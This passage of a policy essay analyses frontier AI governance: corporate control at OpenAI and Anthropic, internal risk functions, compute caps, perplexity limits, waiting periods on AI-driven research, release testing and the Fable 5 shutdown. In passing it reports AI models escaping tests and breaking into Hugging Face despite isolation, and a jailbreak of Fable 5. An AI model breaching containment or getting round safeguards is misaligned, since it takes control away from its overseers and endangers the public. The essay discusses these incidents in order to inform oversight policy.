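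Splitting one developer into two rivals could make both of them more reckless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, where each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when speed depends more on taking risks than on skill. There is some support from banking, where Keeley (1990) found in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that American banks with more market power held more capital and were less likely to default, apparently because they had valuable businesses to lose. When competition eroded their profits, their owners had less to lose from failure.

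A smaller developer also has less money and fewer chips, which might slow it down. The slowdown could be brief, because the developer can borrow or sell shares and rent more computing power, and then it has creditors to satisfy. Anthropic, an independent developer, has contractual commitments of about $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its listing raised about $117 billion, enough for the first year but not for the rest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus, reports revenue of $35 billion over the previous twelve months, though it was growing very quickly. A company in this position has a strong reason to keep releasing better models.

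A standalone Google DeepMind would face similar bills without Google's advertising profits to cover them. But Google has joined the race despite those profits, and its models escaped from tests too. The evidence is too thin to say that large developers are careful. It does suggest that anyone who wants to break up a developer for safety has to explain why two hurried companies would be better than one. The antimonopoly literature does not offer an explanation because it addresses a different question.

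### Separate control

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried keeping the company whole and giving power over its board to a body that is supposed to serve the public. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

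The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change in court, obtained further conditions. The foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures and stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper this is a strong arrangement, because the committee can block a specific decision without first replacing anyone.

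The committee's power is clearest over releases, though, and the July breach happened during a test. Its responsibilities also cover how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safer testing if it had known enough to ask. But OpenAI's leaders had not understood what the sightings in May meant, and it is hard to see how part-time committee members would have done better with the same information.

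The foundation's independence is also incomplete. Its stake in the company was worth roughly $130 billion at the time of the 2025 agreement, so it can give away more money when the company does well. All of its directors except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The conditions gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

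The nonprofit had already found its power to appoint and dismiss hard to use. In November 2023 its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had opposed him left the board. The board had full legal authority to remove him, but this gave it no leverage over employees who could take the company's knowledge elsewhere, and the 2025 conditions do not change that.

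Anthropic's arrangement depends on five classes of shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share gives the trust general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board but no vote on other matters put to shareholders generally. The seven founders together hold one Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote, however many ordinary shares the company issues, so they can decide the elections for the remaining board seats by themselves.

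The trust's majority is four of the board's seven seats, but it only partly controls who fills one of them. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust nominates this director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them, and that the founders are likely to control the committee. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company", and that it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the committee. The trust can therefore be sure of only three votes out of seven. It can stop the founders from filling a majority of the board with their own choices, but it cannot count on winning a vote against them.

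If the trustees thought that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not veto the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing states that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees also could not dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They could remove three directors and choose replacements, who would then need at least one more director's support to stop the release or change the management. This might take weeks, whereas OpenAI's staff decided to let their test continue on the day the alert came in.

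The trust may have other powers that are not public. A Wall Street Journal article, published by the Swiss magazine Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) four days before the filing, said the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post on the rules before the listing, loops (2026) found that the company had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A warning would give the trustees time to act through their directors, but it is weaker than a veto. loops also notes that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public at that time, and that the voting agreement might restrict the trust's choice of directors.

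The trust did not fully use its powers. When loops wrote in October, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May, and the rules then let the chief executive, Amodei, break tied votes. With three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere, he would have had the deciding vote if the board split along those lines, provided there was no conflict of interest. Zinner reports that one of the five trustee positions was also vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

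The trustees have impressive careers, mostly outside AI. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank and a former chair of the Federal Reserve alongside Stubbs. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That seems fair, though good governance might have been enough to catch several of OpenAI's mistakes. A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that this affected any decision, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers. A rule barring trustees from such moves for a few years would be easy to write.

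Non-founder employees have their own class of shares, which carry votes on a few special matters. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders' power will eventually lapse. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds their share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The trust would then be far more powerful. Until then, the trust is best seen as a slow check on the founders that works best when they do not fight it.

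OpenAI's foundation can stop a release, but its wealth grows with the company's. Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a release, though they also don't profit from the company's success. No situation has yet tested whether the power to stop a release matters more than financial independence. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of Anthropic's commitments to come when public benefit becomes expensive, according to Head Topics.

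### Separate functions inside the company

The mildest form of separation changes who reports to whom. Banks usually describe it as three lines of defence. The people who run a business manage its risks day to day. A risk office sets limits and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check whether the first two groups are doing what they claim, and report to the board instead of to management. The groups have to share information freely, but none should control another's budget, pay or promotions.

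Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that AI companies should copy the third line, internal audit. An audit team could find weaknesses in risk management that would otherwise go unnoticed, and staff could take their concerns to it. At OpenAI, an auditor who followed up a sample of incident reports in June might have discovered that the sightings in May had not reached the right leaders. But auditors look at samples, usually some time after the event, and a board that wants a product released can ignore them.

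The best evidence on risk offices comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), which scores large American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, on how strong and independent their risk functions were. The score reflects whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflects how often the board's risk committee met and whether any of its independent directors had banking experience. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days.

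From 1995 to 2010, when a bank's score was higher in one year, its tail risk tended to be lower and its profits higher in the next. Because the comparison is within each bank over time, the result can't be explained by some banks always being cautious. It cannot fully rule out that a bank which had recently become more cautious both hired a powerful risk officer and cut its risks, in which case the officer would deserve less of the credit. Still, this is better evidence than exists for any of the arrangements at AI companies. It is evidence about the risk officer's status as much as their separation, since a badly paid risk officer in a distant office would have scored low, however independent. The director's banking experience also counted, and a similar index for AI would presumably measure whether anyone on the board understands how models are trained and tested.

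NASA offers a more detailed design. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without disaster, and NASA had come to see these strikes as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff attended the key meetings but said almost nothing.

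The board recommended a technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a launch was ready. OpenAI had no body with these last two powers on 27 June. Under a technical authority, the on-call staff could still have stopped the test, but they could have let it continue only if someone outside the project agreed that the alert was harmless.

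The usual objection to separating safety staff from frontier work is that they soon stop understanding it. Methods change within months, and much of what matters never gets written down. A safety engineer who reads reports about a training run will miss things that one who helped to set it up would notice. Separated staff also tend to lose influence, because researchers listen to colleagues who have built things. In 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling very capable AI and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and OpenAI dissolved it. Being a separate team with a promised budget did not help much, because other people controlled the computers.

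This is a good argument against putting safety staff in a separate building, but a weaker one against giving them a separate boss. NASA set up an independent technical authority in 2005 and within a couple of years moved it into the engineering departments of its field centres, which were closer to the work but still outside each programme's chain of command. An AI developer could similarly have risk staff sit with the training and testing teams, read the same logs and attend the same meetings, while a chief risk officer decides their pay and promotion. They might still come to share the views of the people around them, and rotating them every year or two to prevent this would lose some of the knowledge that the arrangement is meant to keep.

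The July test was meant to measure how dangerous the models were, so the risk came from work that most companies would assign to safety staff. A structure that relied on safety staff to check researchers would have missed it. People who run dangerous-capability tests need an independent check as much as people who train models do, but in a small safety department, the only people qualified to check the tests may be the ones running them.

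## Limits on computing power and on using new models to build the next

A company that gives its safety staff a separate boss, or moves its tests into a subsidiary, can still train the most powerful model it can afford. A compute cap limits how much computing power the company can use for training. A waiting period stops it from using a new model to help build the next ones for a fixed time after training.

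### What a compute cap counts

Developers train models by running an enormous number of simple calculations on specialised chips, usually counted in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. A company would struggle to hide a run of this size because an inspector could compare its reported total with its chip purchases and electricity bills.

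Existing laws set a threshold of training computation that triggers duties. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York use 10²⁶. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the EU's duties for the most powerful models, which include evaluating them, testing them against attack and reporting serious incidents. A developer may train a model far above any of these thresholds if it does what the law requires. A cap, by contrast, forbids training beyond the limit, even if the developer tests the model well.

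A fixed number becomes outdated whether it is used as a threshold or a ceiling. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to Anthropic, puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, so the European threshold is now about 1% of what the leaders use. It covers companies that few people would call frontier developers. A fixed ceiling becomes more restrictive as the leaders want to use more computing power, which gives them more reason to lobby against it or evade it.

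A cap on each training run would also leave out the many smaller experiments in which researchers work out what to train. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping all the computing power a developer uses to make models more capable. Each company would regularly report how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the reports. In their example, a developer uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers, 4% for classifiers that screen for misuse and 4% for other research, and leaves 7% idle. A 15% cap would force it to move about three quarters of its capabilities computing to other uses.

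Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

The auditor's job would be harder than checking a single run. Counting chips is easy, but someone has to decide whether an experiment on making models follow instructions more reliably is capabilities research or safety research. Serving customers also helps research, and the example accounts for this by including the 2% of that work that the developer trains on. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Reports on computing use should be harder to game, since an auditor can at least check the total, but a company could still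 put work in the wrong category.

A percentage cap also allows more computing for capabilities as a developer's total grows. Going from 64% to 15% cuts capabilities computing by a factor of 4.3, but a developer that doubled its total every year would return to its original amount in about two years. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this, but would become outdated in the same way as a fixed ceiling on training runs.

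### Getting more from the same computing power

Better algorithms let a developer train a better model with the same number of operations. Suppose improvements triple the value of each operation every year. After two years, a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that previously needed 9 × 10²⁶. The regulator could lower the ceiling to compensate, but developers employ the people who know how fast the algorithms are improving. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a commenter from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, who believes that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from this kind of efficiency.

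Developers also improve models after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They reward the model for solving problems correctly, and they let it write out its reasoning at length before it answers, which uses extra computing power for every question. thezvi reads OpenAI's own measurements as showing that its pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages, and a cap on pretraining alone would have missed it. A cap on all training would have covered the reward-based training but not the longer reasoning.

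A cap on all research computing, like Larsen and Dean's, should at least slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers find them by running experiments, which need chips. A cap on only the largest runs would leave researchers free to keep looking.

### Limits based on the model itself

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed measuring the model instead of the computing power used to build it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/4 in another. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.04, is the model's log-perplexity. Raising e to the power of 1.04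 gives a perplexity of about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for its newest models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. The models learned advanced mathematics and hacking during this seemingly modest increase.

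Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to monitor models reaches a set milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, extends this to a series of thresholds and suggests that the first should depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Pachocki gives no number or date for the first limit. His proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

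Perplexity has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger training runs. A developer can also track it during training and stop before it reaches a set limit. But Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, admits several weaknesses. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, so a regulator could not tell from the score whether a model could design a pathogen. It also does not measure gains after pretraining, including those from reasoning, so a perplexity limit would have allowed almost everything OpenAI achieved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

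The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, since some text is impossible to predict. Pachocki expects that smaller improvements in score will bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor. Evenly spaced thresholds would then allow increasingly large leaps between checks.

A limit would also give companies a reason to make their scores look worse. A developer could put less effort into pretraining and more into the later stages, which the score does not measure, or argue for test data on which its models do poorly. Regulators would need to control a secret test set and test the finished model separately.

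The strictest proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it in September 2026. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies and says the agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds.

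The summary's definition of superintelligence covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. Some current models arguably qualify already. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives a narrower definition, an AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains. Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity. A developer might not know that a model met either definition until after building it. Prevention would therefore depend mostly on the pause on advanced AI, but the summary does not give a number for what counts as advanced.

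Sanders and Casar's bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Casar responded to Amodei's proposals for slowing AI by repeating that governments must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and some safety experts agree that slowing down would not be enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and companies can build it safely.

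### The waiting period

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then speed up development of the next ones. Current models cannot do this without people, but they already help a great deal. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

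Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal speed limit on using new models to build the next, which he compares to the control rods that keep a nuclear chain reaction from running away. For 60 to 90 days after it finished training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a developer could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable, for example by having it write training code. The developer could probably still use it for safety and security work, including alignment, which means making models do what people intend. The wait would give people time to study the model. Afterwards, the developer could use it to help build more capable models, and a new waiting period would apply to the next significantly better model. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

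Anthropic has begun a trial with a wait of only 14 days, and exempts alignment, security and safety work. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model while it improves security. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider checks the 14 days and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Both complaints are fair. Letting outsiders read a log of every job that used the new model would deal with the first. The exemption is a harder problem, since better tools for finding faults in a model can also help to make it more capable.

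A toy model with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how much the wait could slow development. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build the first generation of models and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Generations five to eight would take 11.25, 5.6, 2.8 and 1.4 days, or about 21 days in total. If all capability work stopped for 14 days before each generation, the four would take 77 days. With a 60-day stop, they would take 261 days. The wait matters much more as generations get shorter, since a 14-day stop adds 16% to the second generation but makes the eighth eleven times as long.

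But a waiting period restricts only the new model, and researchers could carry on with an older one. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues while it delays its next big training run. Suppose that every generation needs the same amount of research, that each model does it twice as fast as the one before, and that the developer always uses the newest model whose wait is over. In generation five, the previous model works at half the newest model's speed during the 14-day wait, completing what the newest model could have done in seven days. The newest model then finishes the remaining work in 4.25 days. The generation takes 18.25 days, compared with 25.25 if all work had stopped during the wait.

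| Days taken | No wait | 14 days, all work stops | 14 days, older models continue | 60 days, all work stops | 60 days, older models continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 5 | 11.3 | 25.3 | 18.3 | 71.3 | 30.0 |
| Generation 6 | 5.6 | 19.6 | 11.3 | 65.6 | 22.5 |
| Generation 7 | 2.8 | 16.8 | 7.0 | 62.8 | 15.0 |
| Generation 8 | 1.4 | 15.4 | 5.6 | 61.4 | 11.3 |
| Generations 5 to 8 | 21 | 77 | 42 | 261 | 79 |
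| All eight | 359 | 457 | 401 | 779 | 499 |

If older models keep doing research during a 60-day wait, the wait slows generations five to eight about as much as a complete 14-day halt would. The generations also keep getting shorter, whereas under a complete halt none could take less time than the waiting period. People would still get 60 days to study each model before it joined the research, which is what Amodei mainly wants. But when the developer finished generation eight, four models would still be waiting, and the people responsible would have to study all four at once.

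The toy model probably exaggerates how fast the later generations would go. A large training run takes weeks however clever the researchers are, unless the developer has far more chips than it needs. If new models were no better at research than old ones, the waiting period would not slow research at all, because the old models would do just as well. An advantage of the rule is therefore that it slows developers little while AI contributes little to AI research, and much more from roughly the point where Amodei thinks the danger begins.

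### Buffers that tighten when progress speeds up

A regulator could also adjust the limits as conditions change. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international bank rules known as Basel III introduced a capital buffer that supervisors can raise when credit grows unusually fast. Mehta proposes something similar for internal deployment (a developer's use of models inside the company). Mehta would score each model in three ways and tighten controls when scores worsen, for example through stronger network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and more audits.

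The main score, "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1: autonomy (how independently it can act) and reach (how many systems and users it could affect). A model trained with 10²⁷ operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2, would score 10²⁶. A perfectly isolated model would have zero reach and therefore score zero, so Mehta adds a small minimum reach for highly capable models. This seems wise, given that OpenAI's models were supposed to be isolated when they broke into Hugging Face, but it is unclear how large the minimum should be.

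Mehta measures autonomy against the most autonomous system so far, and reach against the most widely deployed one. When a more autonomous system appears, every older model's score falls, even though none has become safer. Mehta considers this moving scale appropriate for monitoring the whole industry, but it would need an absolute measure alongside it.

Another score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and their access. Full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1, and ordinary use through an interface has a weight of 0.2. A thousand hours by a fully independent tester with ordinary access would therefore count as 200. If the developer gave the same tester full access, those hours would count as 1,000. Mehta stresses that the weights are placeholders. The remaining score measures how consistently the model behaves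 safely under pressure from testers.

Controls would tighten across the industry when a "capability surge index" rose. The index would track the growth rate of the leading developers' combined compute-at-risk, along with results on dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks. Mehta wants to measure growth over weeks or a few quarters because AI changes faster than credit does. The US agencies Mehta suggests for the job have no power to demand reports or enforce controls, so the plan would start as a voluntary pilot.

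Unlike a bank's capital buffer, which covers losses when they happen, Mehta's buffers of testing hours can only make a model's escape less likely. Whether they do depends on how well the scores track danger, which nobody has yet tested.

### Rivals, newcomers and the meaning of "new"

The most common objection is that an American limit would not bind China. Hot Air reports that Chinese companies released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that one from Moonshot AI came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a quality index. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the toy model, a 60-day wait per generation with older models still working delays the eighth generation by about 140 days, which would use up much of a six-month lead. A complete 60-day halt per generation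 delays it by 420 days, longer than even a twelve-month lead. These are toy numbers, and they assume that Chinese developers would keep up their pace without American progress to learn from.

That assumption is doubtful. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and less valuable secrets to steal. This applies only to Chinese progress that depends on copying, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of it does. thezvi thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while negotiating with China on safety.

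In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in more than one country stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). Its 14-day trial drops this condition, which makes the trial less ambitious but more likely to happen. An agreement with China would be better than a domestic rule, and it looks slightly more likely than before, since China's AI safety framework warns about self-improving AI and the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

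Critics also suspect that limits would protect the companies that already lead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at rich developers would let those developers write the rules and shut others out. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic can afford government testing and embedded evaluators with the money from its stock-market listing, while a company trying to catch up would pay the same costs out of much less money. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. But Hot Air reports that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models by the 10²⁵ threshold, which would cover companies well beyond the leaders.

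The strength of this objection depends on the measure. A percentage cap on research computing could hurt newcomers badly. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for capabilities research, while a challenger with 100,000 chips and no customers yet could use only 15,000. To avoid this, the law would have to exempt smaller companies or cap the absolute amount of research computing. A waiting period would favour newcomers if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, because a company catching up could use its newest models immediately.

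Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, has suggested an extreme form of this, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The company with the top-ranked model would promise not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else would get access to it. Howard claims that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, but it would advance as soon as a rival used the model to build a better one. Howard himself opposes slowing down, and offered the idea as a challenge to companies that say they want to. The idea shows that a rule can slow the leader and help everyone else, which would give a runner-up a selfish reason to support it. A company that proposes a waiting period in a close race may have the same motive.

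The trigger for the waiting period may be the hardest part to write. If it applies only to "significantly" more capable models, a developer could avoid waiting by improving its model in small steps. If it applies to every update, developers would have a reason to save up improvements and release them in one large jump, which would be harder to study. The law could instead compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small steps added up. It would also have to start the clock when a model first reached the threshold, even in the middle of training. Otherwise a developer could use a half-trained model to help build its successor and declare the training finished whenever that suited it.

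## Restrictions on releasing models

After training a powerful model, a developer must decide who outside the company may use it. In 2026, both the American government and developers restricted that choice. The mildest restriction is to release a model only to selected users. Testing before release is stricter, and a licence is stricter still, because the developer cannot release the model without one. A government can also force a company to withdraw a model already in public use.

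### Release to selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that on 2 June Anthropic announced it was expanding the group from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

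This head start works only if the partners fix their software before attackers get a comparable model. By June OpenAI had announced a cyber-capable model, so the partners could not count on having much time. Organisations outside the group benefit when a partner repairs widely used software, such as a browser, but the partners have little reason to look for flaws in a small hospital's custom booking system.

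Anthropic then made the arrangement more permanent. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a restricted group. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. The company kept this split for its September versions, limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Because the underlying model still has the dangerous abilities, the public version is only about as safe as its safeguards.

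### Testing before release

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that created a voluntary framework for testing models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The National Security Agency and other agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify, and help developers choose the trusted partners. According to Mondaq, the order contains no criteria for choosing these partners.

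Officials finished the framework in early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for covering a model is classified, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration decided to keep the framework itself private. Hiding the test questions is reasonable because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, but hiding the rules that companies have to follow is harder to justify. A test of hacking ability could also miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

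The government's established testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under agreements with developers but has no power to restrict the models. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers this too small for systematic testing.

OpenAI proposed in June that Congress should make CAISI's tests mandatory. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, and a test takes one team 30 days. With 30 models a year, CAISI would need about two and a half teams working continuously. If it had three teams and all five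 developers submitted models in the same week with a 30-day deadline, two models could be released without a finished test. A developer with something to hide would have a reason to submit its model when CAISI was busiest.

Congress could instead bar developers from releasing a model until CAISI had finished evaluating it. Understaffing at CAISI would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones, but developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger budget for it, whereas OpenAI's version would give them a reason to keep the budget small.

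A test that cannot block a release could still warn customers, and a developer that released a model after a bad result would struggle to convince a court that it had not known of the risk. OpenAI's plan includes liability for severe harms, but Khan notes that it does so in a single principle, which lawmakers would have to turn into a workable standard.

### Licences

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need certification before they can carry passengers. His proposal would require outside testing of the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism. TechCentral reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards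 body.

The United States has no such licensing law. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. Even so, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner's reasoning, set out earlier in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, rests heavily on what happened to GPT-5.6.

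OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch. Two weeks before the limited release, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Conner argues that OpenAI must have understood what could happen to a company that refused.

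*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of Conner's, also described the June order as in practice an involuntary preapproval system. That description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI had a product ready and waited for permission to sell it. The arrangement was weaker than a real licence because OpenAI could legally have said no, but worse in that a company refused a real licence can usually read the rules and appeal. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

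OpenAI lost about two weeks to the delay, which is a small loss if officials used the time to find and fix problems, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls review before release reasonable in principle, but notes that the government never published how it chose the organisations that got early access.

### Forced withdrawal

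On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

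Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, this had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. TechCentral reported that in one case the model had also written code to exploit a flaw. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders backed Anthropic's view in an open letter. An anonymous senior White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate before turning to export controls. The government disclosed no specific threat, so it is hard to judge whether the order was an overreaction.

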